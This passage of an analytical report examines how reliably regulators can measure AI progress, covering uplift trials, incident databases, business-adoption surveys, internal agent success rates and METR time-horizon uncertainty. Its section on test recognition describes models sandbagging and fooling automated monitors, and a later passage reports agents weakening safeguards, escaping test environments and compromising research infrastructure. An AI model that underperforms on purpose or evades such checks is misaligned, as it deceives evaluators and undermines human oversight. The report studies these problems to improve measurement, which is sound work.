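Such a rise may be due to chance. Suppose each trial has ten people with the model and ten without it, and the standard deviation of the scores in each group is 40 percent of the group's average. The 95 percent confidence interval is then about 1.3 to 2.6 for an uplift of 1.82, and about 1.4 to 2.8 for an uplift of 1.97. Both intervals include the threshold. Even if the two models were equally helpful, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead in 38 percent of such comparisons. Each group would need about 400 people for a difference this small to be statistically significant.

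A lower reading for Opus 4.6 doesn't establish a decline either. Three noisy readings of an unchanging quantity will often go up and then down. Participants may also differ between trials. A group with more laboratory experience could do well without the model, which would reduce the measured uplift even if the model had improved.

AISI did publish an interval for one of its own trials. People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The whole interval is well above 1, so the models almost certainly helped. But this figure can't extend Anthropic's series, which uses ratios of scores rather than odds. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54 percent with AI, which is 2.7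 times as high.

A better-written protocol also doesn't mean that someone could carry it out. Anterola and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, some of which depend on information and others on materials and manual skill. If a person has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 2 percent chance of completing the laboratory work, perfect planning help raises the overall chance only from 1 to 2 percent. Help with the laboratory work could matter far more, but the evidence there is weakest. They therefore decline to set a threshold for biology until those stages are better measured. They also warn that laboratory automation is already weakening the physical barriers.

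### When models recognise a test

All these tests assume that the model is trying. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anterola and colleagues mention this as another possible explanation for the lower uplift from Opus 4.6, since newer models recognise tests more often.

A constant amount of sandbagging would largely cancel out of the trend, like other shared errors, but a change in how often models recognise tests would distort it. Suppose three successive models can solve 40, 50 and 60 percent of a set of tasks. They recognise the test in 0, 20 and 50 percent of attempts, and in those attempts they solve only half as many tasks as they could. Their scores will be 40, 45 and 45 percent, so progress will appear to level off even though capability rose steadily.

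AISI found that models can sandbag when instructed to, and can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors. As of December 2025, it had not caught any model sandbagging without being instructed to. Its researchers look for sandbagging with monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning, and with probes that check its internal activity for signs of deception. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't always get.

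On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as tasks became harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools. One likely reason is that deliberate failures are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes, which are more common on difficult tasks. If a new series of tests shows more suspected sandbagging, a regulator therefore can't be sure that the models have changed, because harder tasks can also produce more false alarms. Models trained to imitate weaker ones were harder to catch than models simply told to underperform.

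AI Futures Project recommends further training on the tested tasks to catch companies that hide a model's abilities, and this could help here as well. If a little training raises the score a lot, the model probably had the ability already. Evaluators could also publish how often each model appeared to recognise the test, and its score with and without the attempts where it did. The comparison would be imperfect, since the simplest and most artificial tasks may be the easiest both to recognise and to solve.

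## Series built from incidents and real-world use

Data from ordinary use avoid the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. People can count the harms AI systems have caused, survey businesses on whether they use AI, or check how often a company's staff get what they asked a model for. But these figures can change even when the models don't, because they also depend on human behaviour, such as which accidents journalists report and which jobs people trust AI to do.

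### How people count incidents

Anyone can submit a published account of an incident to the Partnership on AI's AI Incident Database. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database.

The OECD's monitor automates most of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the news intelligence platform Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into "events". The monitor then identifies which events are AI incidents, in which AI led to harm, or hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Another AI system sorts them by country, sector, severity, type of harm and who suffered it, according to the OECD. The two descriptions of the monitor give different figures for how much news it processes. One gives 150,000 articles a day, the other 150,000 sources and more than a million stories a day.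 A larger search will find incidents that a smaller one would miss, so anyone comparing two years needs to know how much news the monitor covered in each.

Incident totals depend heavily on the method used to count them. The OECD's monitor listed workers among those affected in 600 incidents, while a search of the AI Incident Database for labour-related cases found 57. The two searches used different criteria, which explains some of the gap.

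Reports required by law are a newer source of incident data. Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports can include events that never reach the press, but the definitions are narrow. In California, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death or injury. California will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year from 2027, so the public doesn't yet have a series from this source.

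### Why a count can double when AI is no more dangerous

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported

Suppose that in one year people give AI agents 500 million tasks, four in every million cause an incident, and 5 percent of incidents get into the database. That makes 2,000 incidents, of which 100 are on record. The next year the database records 200. At least four different histories would produce that number:

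| What changed | Tasks | Incidents per million tasks | Share reported | Recorded incidents | Recorded per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 500 million | 4 | 5% | 100 | 0.2 |
| Use doubled | 1,000 million | 4 | 5% | 200 | 0.2 |
| Reporting doubled | 500 million | 4 | 10% | 200 | 0.4 |
| AI became twice as dangerous | 500 million | 8 | 5% | 200 | 0.4 |
| Use and reporting doubled, and AI became twice as safe | 1,000 million | 2 | 10% | 200 | 0.2 |

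Dividing by the number of tasks corrects for growth in use, but it can't distinguish more danger from more reporting. In the last row, it even hides an improvement. Reporting may rise because newspapers assign more journalists to AI, because a famous case makes editors interested in similar ones, or because a new law requires companies to report.

Counting events instead of articles helps a little, since an event with 500 articles then counts the same as one with five. But the count can still rise because people write about small events that nobody would have covered a year earlier.

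*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, intermittent or falling. These shares are useful for measuring media attention, but a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that a danger is receding. If reports of cyberattacks rose from 100 to 150 while all reports rose from 1,000 to 2,000, the cyberattack share would fall from 10 to 7.5 percent.

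The share of incidents that get reported is unknown, but officials could estimate it by comparing two lists. Suppose a news-based list has 120 incidents, companies' mandatory reports contain 80, and 40 appear in both. The news list then includes half of the incidents that companies reported. If it also includes half of those they didn't report, the true total is 240. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, serious incidents tend to get onto both, so the true total is probably higher. Only officials could make this comparison for California, because the public summaries won't identify individual incidents.

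### The Census question

Incident rates need a measure of use as their denominator. The best-known official measure in the United States comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks a sample of employers every two weeks about their recent business. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks.

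The share answering yes was 3.7 percent in September 2023. It rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank. On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the question to ask about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17.3 percent.

At the earlier pace of about 0.27 percentage points a month, the share would have risen by about half a point between September and November, but it rose by 7.3. Nearly all of the jump therefore came from the new question, which counts a furniture maker that uses a chatbot to write advertisements as an AI user. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* gives the same explanation and treats the change as a natural experiment in how much wording matters. The wording may not explain all of it, however. The U.S. Census Bureau's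 *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) mentions that a set of supplementary AI questions began on the same day, and extra questions on a topic can affect how people answer the main one.

If a rule took effect when business use of AI grew by half within a year, a change in a questionnaire's wording would have triggered it. Poleg includes the series in an online dashboard and avoids this problem by plotting the data from each wording as a separate line, with a visible break between them.

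Under the new wording, AI use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. Among the largest firms, those with 250 or more employees, 37 percent used AI.

This difference matters because the headline figure counts every firm equally. Suppose there are 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 16 percent of the small firms and 37 percent of the large ones use AI, then about 18 percent of all the firms use it, but those firms employ 34 percent of the workers. The second number is better for a regulator who wants to know how many people a faulty system could affect.

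The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives a little advance warning. At the beginning of 2025, around 9 percent said they did, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use was in line with that by the end of June. The forecast for the first half of 2026 was slightly too high. More than 20 percent of firms expected to use AI, but no more than 20 percent were using it in May.

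### What company staff give to models

A yes-or-no question like the Census Bureau's can't show how much a firm uses AI. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and by October the median had reached $2,400. OpenAI would have given the same answer both times. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, so the dollar figure isn't an ideal denominator either.

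These numbers come from two reports that OpenAI published under the same main title. The first, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), also covered how often agents succeed at the work researchers give them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the others by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person had stepped in at least once.

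OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, used an updated method to calculate how often agents finished a task with no human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

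OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. That could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because success varies so much between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from 30 to 60 percent, the overall success rate would rise from 41 to 57 percent with no improvement in the agents. A change in tasks could just as easily hide real progress, because people who come to trust an agent give it harder work, which lowers its success rate.

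The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes Anthropic's own series, in which Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The 26 percent cannot be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's 46 percent, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all work, including work that nobody gave to an agent, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that agents received.

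### The dispute over the internal figures

Naam used data like these to compare calculated time horizons with companies' internal ones. For the same models at an 80 percent success rate, the calculated horizon was 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times the internal one at Google. For the strongest models available at the start of September, the calculated horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

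OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range, and draw METR's logistic curve through both points:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

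The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so the short internal horizon is not an artefact of Naam's arithmetic. The bottom row also fits Naam's finding that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters predicted, but the row above it does not. At a 50 percent success rate, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is not far from the 3.6 months that METR reports. The 80 percent figures are also less reliable, because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation and depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

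METR and OpenAI measure quite different things:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A set collection, the same for every model | Whatever researchers chose to hand over |
| Human time | Measured or estimated for skilled people new to the task | Estimated for each task |
| Success | Mostly decided by automatic scoring | Judged by an AI classifier in the September report |
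| Instructions | Written to be clear and complete | Written by busy colleagues |

In OpenAI's data, a researcher may also have intervened because the agent was stuck, or because the researcher had forgotten to mention something or had a better idea halfway through. METR's agents never work with a person who changes the assignment.

Naam's article lists three objections from critics, and the most damaging is that some real requests can't succeed, for instance because the data don't exist or the agent lacks permission to use a computer. If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1, its 80 percent horizon is 2 hours. If 15 percent of its assignments are impossible at every length, the 50 percent horizon falls to 5.6 hours and the 80 percent horizon falls to 30 minutes. With 20 percent impossible, there is no 80 percent horizon. A moderate share of impossible requests could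 therefore keep the 80 percent horizon at a few minutes even while agents got much better at everything else, which is the pattern in OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's researchers still couldn't rely on agents for long tasks, but this would be partly because some of the tasks are impossible.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. OpenAI's staff use OpenAI's models, so a comparison with the best model from any company exaggerates the gap. This can help explain why the ratio for OpenAI is 133 in one comparison and 33 in the other, but it can't explain why the lower ratio is as high as 33. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam criticises it for not doing so.

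The remaining objection is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Naam extrapolated the long horizons from index scores, and METR never measured them. The short horizons are uncertain too. If difficulty varies as little between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks in real work as Fithian found it does in METR's tasks, a small error in the estimated success rate could turn a 12-minute horizon into one of 2 or 30 minutes. That would change the ratio of 33 to anything from about 13 to 200.

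Part of the gap may arise because the two measures count different people's hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, converting them to contractor hours using the factor of 5 to 18 from the study by Kwa and colleagues would reduce a ratio of 33 to roughly 2 to 7.

Naam's claim that real progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest depends on the 80 percent figures, so it is less certain than the gap itself. Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end, although it was automating some parts of the work. This agrees with Naam's general picture, but it is harder to weigh as evidence because an agent that can finish only short tasks could still speed up research a great deal if there were enough of them.

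### Too late to be the only trigger

Regulators can use observation to check whether their tests measure the right thing. If a model's test scores double but its success rate at real work barely changes, the tests probably miss something that matters at work. Unlike a single time horizon, OpenAI's breakdown by type of task also shows the parts of AI research that agents can do unaided.

Incident data can also reveal dangers that nobody wrote a test for. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and in November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, according to EconoTimes. A regulator would have to decide whether to count such a case as one incident or 80. A monitor that groups news articles by event might well record only one.

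Incident data comes too late to prevent a first incident, which requires evidence of what a model might be able to do. OpenAI responded to both kinds of evidence over the summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used to run training environments, and it later paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it put further restrictions on one model, Astra, because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

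Publication also takes time. OpenAI published its October success rates in mid-November and gave no date for the next update. However, it wants a law requiring AI companies to track publicly how much AI is speeding up AI research, which would make the data more regular.

A period with no reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. If people give a new model a million tasks and nothing goes wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about three incidents per million, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none. If only a tenth of incidents get reported, the true rate could be as high as about 30 per million even when no one has reported any.

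Incident counts can work as triggers for common, limited harms such as fraud, where the first hundred cases give enough warning to prevent the next ten thousand. They don't work for biological attacks, because the rule is supposed to prevent even the first one.

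## How uncertain the published figures are

Rules meant to prevent even a first disaster have to rely on estimates of what models can do, and some of these estimates are very rough. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Newer models have overtaken Opus 4.6, but METR has explained in unusual detail where the uncertainty in this estimate comes from.

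The upper end of the interval is more than 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings. The two ends are about 13 months of progress apart at the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November.

### How METR calculates the interval

Opus 4.6 attempted about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. METR could have written many other tasks, and a different selection would have given a different horizon. To estimate how different, METR uses a method called a hierarchical bootstrap, which makes new selections out of the old one:

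1. Draw 80 families at random from the 80, returning each one after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks within each chosen family in the same way.
3. Draw attempts at each chosen task in the same way.
4. Fit the logistic curve to the resulting data and record the horizon.

METR repeats this many times, and the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the horizons is the confidence interval.

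The bootstrap resamples task families first because a model that can solve one task can often solve similar ones, so similar tasks add little information. Repeated attempts at the same task add even less. Fithian and Drew Nguyen calculated that if attempts were independent, a model would always succeed or always fail on about 60 percent of tasks, but the actual figure was 83 percent. Running each task 60 times instead of six would therefore narrow the interval very little, while adding new tasks would narrow it much more.

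METR explained in January 2026 that the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. If a company disputed its result and an evaluator reran the same tasks, the second figure would probably be much closer to the first than the interval suggests. But that agreement would not show whether the tasks were a fair selection.

Two models can also differ in capability even when their intervals overlap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a horizon about half as long as that of Opus 4.6, but still inside the Opus 4.6 interval. Both models took the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would have raised both estimates. METR resamples tasks separately for each model, which ignores this shared effect. A regulator who wants to know whether one model is better should ask the evaluator to use the same resampled tasks for both models and record the ratio of their horizons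 each time. The interval for that ratio would usually be narrower than one from separate resampling.

### Why the interval widens near the top

To measure a model's horizon, evaluators need some tasks that it can do and some that it can't. METR had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that only 19 of METR's tasks took people longer than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least sometimes and never solved the other five.

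Any given family has a 37 percent chance of being left out of a resample. If those five tasks came from three families, nearly 5 percent of resamples would contain none of them. Little would then keep the fitted curve from extending far to the right, and the horizon could come out at several days. The 95 percent interval cuts off only the highest 2.5 percent of results, so its upper end would come from one of these resamples.

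A single task can change an estimate a great deal. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, before it corrected an error in its calculation. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing one task might have changed this to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the estimate to 5.5 times the estimate. The interval for the previous model, Opus 4.5, was similarly lopsided. A reader's comment on shash42's *how to game the metr plot* (2025) quotes an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The lower end is more informative because it depends on tasks the model solved.

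In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Regulators could not have enforced a legal threshold of 20 hours until METR added longer tasks in November.

### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap covers the choice of tasks and the luck of individual attempts. In March, METR estimated how large several other sources of error were for recent models:

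| Source of error | Size | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Shape of the fitted curve | 50% horizons up to 35% lower, 80% horizons up to twice as long | No |
| Use of public tasks | 50% horizon 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, usually within 5–10% for other models | No |
| Noise in human times | 50% horizons perhaps 30% lower, 80% horizons perhaps 20% higher | No |

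METR considers the choice of tasks the most important of these, but most of the others would lower the 50 percent horizon itself, not just widen the interval around it.

The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. When METR fits the curve, one failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9 percent counts as much as ten failures on tasks with even odds, because ln(0.001) is ten times ln(0.5). Such failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50 percent horizon and shortens the 80 percent horizon.

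As a test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's performance strictly better, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A company could therefore escape a rule with a 10-hour threshold by fixing its model's mistakes on easy tasks. The 80 percent horizon can fall when a model improves at hard tasks, as METR acknowledged in January. Both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so a change at one end affects the other.

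METR also tried other curves. Among reasonable methods, the longest 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest 80 percent horizon was about twice the shortest. METR tested the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the model's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

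About 15 percent of the tasks are public, so developers could train on them. Removing them lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which could be a sign of such training. The public tasks that mattered most were the five machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. METR thinks Opus 4.6 did better because it is good at this kind of work, in which the aim is to make a program or model perform as well as possible. Even if METR is right, a handful of tasks added several hours to the estimate.

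### Noise in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but people's times vary a lot. METR compared several people's times on the same tasks and estimated that 80 percent of individual times are within a factor of about three of the true length. Where nobody completed a task and a researcher guessed its length, 80 percent of guesses are within a factor of four.

These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, most of which are probably shorter than their recorded times. This makes the best models look more capable than they are. Suppose METR records a task as taking 24 hours. It might really take 8 hours, if the person timed was slow or the estimate was too high, or it might really take 72. The first is much more likely, because METR had many more tasks of around 8 hours than of 72.

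METR couldn't remove the noise, so it added more to see what happened. The technique is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR made 200 copies of the data for each of several noise levels, randomly lengthened or shortened the human times in each copy, and recalculated the horizons. It then fitted the formula

horizon with extra noise / original horizon = e^(βλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the noise already in the data, and β measures how strongly the horizon responds to the added noise. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon with no noise.

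For Opus 4.6, β was about 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again (λ = 1) multiplied the horizon by about 1.57 on average. Dividing the original 12 hours by 1.57 gives a noise-free estimate of about 7.6 hours.

This clever method extends a trend into a range where nobody has data. The effect of the added noise varied widely, from no change to a 150 percent increase. For the leading models, METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. As a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as taking exactly 8 hours. This reduced recent horizons by only 10 to 15 percent, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't explain the whole result.

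METR says that reasonable analyses generally stay inside its wide intervals, but combining several changes can move the estimate to the edge. With the noise correction and only private tasks, four different curves gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, around the bottom of the published interval. Other corrections, such as counting people's failed attempts, raise the estimate, so the published figure of 12 hours is not necessarily too high overall.

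### Two outside re-analyses

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation, including the uncertainty from tasks that only a few people attempted. The horizons' confidence intervals became only 14 percent wider, because random errors in separate tasks partly cancel and the choice of tasks had already made the intervals wide. An error that affects every human time in the same direction doesn't cancel, so it could more than double or halve the horizons, though it would barely change the doubling time.

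Fithian and Nguyen found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by replacing METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. The spline did better than a straight line in predicting results on task families left out of the fitting, on all 12 accuracy measures they used.

The change had the largest effect on six AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates were outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The estimates for the strongest models hardly changed. They could become more sensitive as evaluators add tasks longer than 30 hours, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that length.

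Fithian and Nguyen's method also gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Fithian and Nguyen's own spline-based horizons did. So METR's chart may record ability on its tasks well even where its unit is misleading. The flat region also illustrates Lewis's concern that equal steps on a capability scale may represent unequal improvements.

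The 80 percent horizon is even less certain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that METR's 80 percent figures are wrong by about a factor of ten, a far larger difference than any of METR's own variations produces. A law that used this figure to represent reliable performance would have to specify exactly how to calculate it.

### When a rate is more reliable than a level

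Errors that all models share cancel out of the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length does not. Suppose a model has a true horizon of 1 hour and its successor a year later has one of 16 hours:

| Error in the human times | First model | A year later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 16 hours | 3.0 months |
| All times 2.3 times too long | 2.3 hours | 36.8 hours | 3.0 months |
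| Only the long tasks 1.5 times too long | 1 hour | 24 hours | 2.6 months |
| Only the long tasks 1.5 times too short | 1 hour | 10.7 hours | 3.5 months |

METR's noise correction suggests that the third row is a real possibility. It made little difference to the 50 percent horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it cut the figure for Opus 4.6 by 36 percent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025, so a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 means a doubling every three months. With the corrected figure of 7.6 hours, the doubling time is about four and a half months. A trend through many models depends much less on the newest one, but a rule that compared only this year's best model with last year's would include the full error. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test, that bias would also distort the rate, but in the opposite direction.

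Adding tasks can change the estimated rate too. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, a bigger change than any ErnestScribbler found by varying the human times.

The rate also depends on what "horizon" means. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period. People, like models, fail more often on longer tasks, so their success curves cross at a shallow angle, and a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. If the human curve were 72 percent as steep as the model's, each doubling of METR's horizon would move the crossing point by 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 doublings. A trigger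 of "doubling in less than four months" would therefore fire under the paper's definition but not under METR's, though neither definition is wrong.

### What a published figure should carry

A single number with an interval leaves out most of what a regulator needs. For Opus 4.6, a fuller entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 12 hours, at 50 percent success |
| 95% interval | 5.3 to 66 hours, covering the choice of tasks and the luck of attempts |
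| Other defensible analyses | About 5 to 12 hours in METR's variations |
| Evidence near the estimate | 19 tasks over 8 hours, of which the model solved 14 at least sometimes and four reliably |
| Limit of the test | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| Version | Time Horizon 1.1, after the correction of March 2026 |

The entry should also state how many of the long tasks have measured human times rather than estimated ones. The raw task counts are especially useful because they don't depend on a fitted curve. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but the 14 solved tasks convinced her that she had underestimated AI progress.

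Fithian and Nguyen want evaluators to publish two charts alongside their time-horizon estimates. One shows how the difficulty of tasks for AI changes with the time humans take to complete them, which would reveal any ranges where longer tasks are no harder. The other shows each model's predicted success rate on tasks of fixed lengths, such as 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. A regulator could base a trigger on the second chart, such as an 80 percent success rate on four-hour tasks. Evaluators would then know which task lengths to test most thoroughly. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics.

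A rule also has to specify which part of the interval counts. With a threshold of 10 hours, Opus 4.6 would be covered if the rule used the central estimate or the upper end, but not the lower end. If a duty applies only once the lower end passes the threshold, companies benefit from small, noisy tests, because a wide interval keeps them exempt for longer. If it applies once the upper end passes, a company with a harmless model has a reason to pay for more tasks and more accurate measurements of how long they take humans. The upper end is therefore a sensible choice when crossing the threshold leads only to a closer examination. The lower end is easier to justify when crossing the threshold halts training, because a false alarm then does much more harm, but the regulator would have to set a minimum quality for the test.

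## Telling a change of trend from noise

Before reacting to a change in the rate of progress, a regulator has to establish that it happened. If an index rises by 8 points a year for three years and by 12 in the fourth, progress may have sped up, or the latest model may have scored well by luck.

### One line or two

The basic test compares how well one straight line fits the whole series with how well two straight lines fit it, where the two lines meet at a date called the break. Two lines are more flexible, so they never fit worse than one. The analyst therefore has to check whether they fit better by more than chance would explain.

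Take nine made-up readings of an index, six months apart:

| Year | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 101 | 102 | 109 | 114 | 114 | 122 | 132 | 137 | 143 |

The best single line rises by 10.9 points a year, and the sum of its squared errors (SSE) is 57.9. The best pair of lines meets at year 2, with slopes of 7.8 and 14.0 points a year and an SSE of 19.8. A standard measure of the improvement is

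F = (SSE of one line − SSE of two lines) / (SSE of two lines / (n − 3))

Here n is the number of readings, and 3 is the number of quantities the two-line fit estimates once the date is given: a starting level and two slopes. F is 38.1 / (19.8 / 6), or 11.5.

If the analyst had chosen year 2 before seeing the data, random errors around a single straight line would produce an F this large only 1.5 percent of the time. But the analyst tried all seven dates between the first and last readings and kept the best one. The chance that at least one of the seven gives an F this large is between 1.5 percent and about 10 percent, which is seven times as high. To estimate it more closely, the analyst can simulate thousands of series that follow one line with the same amount of noise, find the best break in each, and count how many give an F at least as large.

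Another method, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), charges a price for every quantity estimated:

BIC = n ln(SSE / n) + k ln n

A lower BIC is better, and k is the number of estimated quantities. Adding the second slope and the break date raises BIC by 2 × ln 9 = 4.4, but the better fit lowers it by 9.7, so the model with the break has the lower BIC. Someone who required a false-alarm rate below 1 percent would still reject the break.

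The date is less certain than the change itself. Moving the break six months later raises the SSE to 27.9, which is still less than half that of the single line. The uncertainty about the date matters when people look for a cause, because several important models may have come out within those months.

### A jump, a bend or a curve

Progress can also speed up in ways that two connected lines describe badly. One unusually large training run might lift the series once, after which the old rate resumes. Or the rate might increase a little every year, with no break at all. These three made-up histories all go from 100 to 144 in four years:

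| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 12 points, then the old rate | 100 | 108 | 116 | 136 | 144 | 152 | 176 |
| Slope rises from 8 to 14 | 100 | 108 | 116 | 130 | 144 | 158 | 200 |
| Smooth curve | 100 | 108 | 118 | 130 | 144 | 160 | 220 |

Up to year 5, the change of slope and the smooth curve differ by at most 2 points, so a regulator with noisy readings couldn't tell them apart. By year 8 they differ by 20 points. The jump is easier to recognise, but only with enough readings on both sides of it. If the only readings were at years 0, 2 and 4, they would be the same for the jump and the change of slope.

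### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found a break in the ECI in April 2024, when the yearly rise in the highest score went from about 8 points to about 15, an acceleration of 90 percent. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, but the size of that change depends on which doubling times are compared. *METR Time Horizons* compares recent doublings of about 3.5 months with METR's original seven months and concludes that the rate doubled.

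The ECI's slope before the break depends on a few old models with very uncertain scores. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, scores 109.0, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. A line to GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 127.3 in April 2024, rises by 8 points a year if it starts at GLaM but only 4 if it starts at GPT-3.5. Scores then rose about 17 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the acceleration looks twofold or fourfold depending on the starting model. Joining two models is much cruder than fitting a line to all the record holders, but either way progress got faster.

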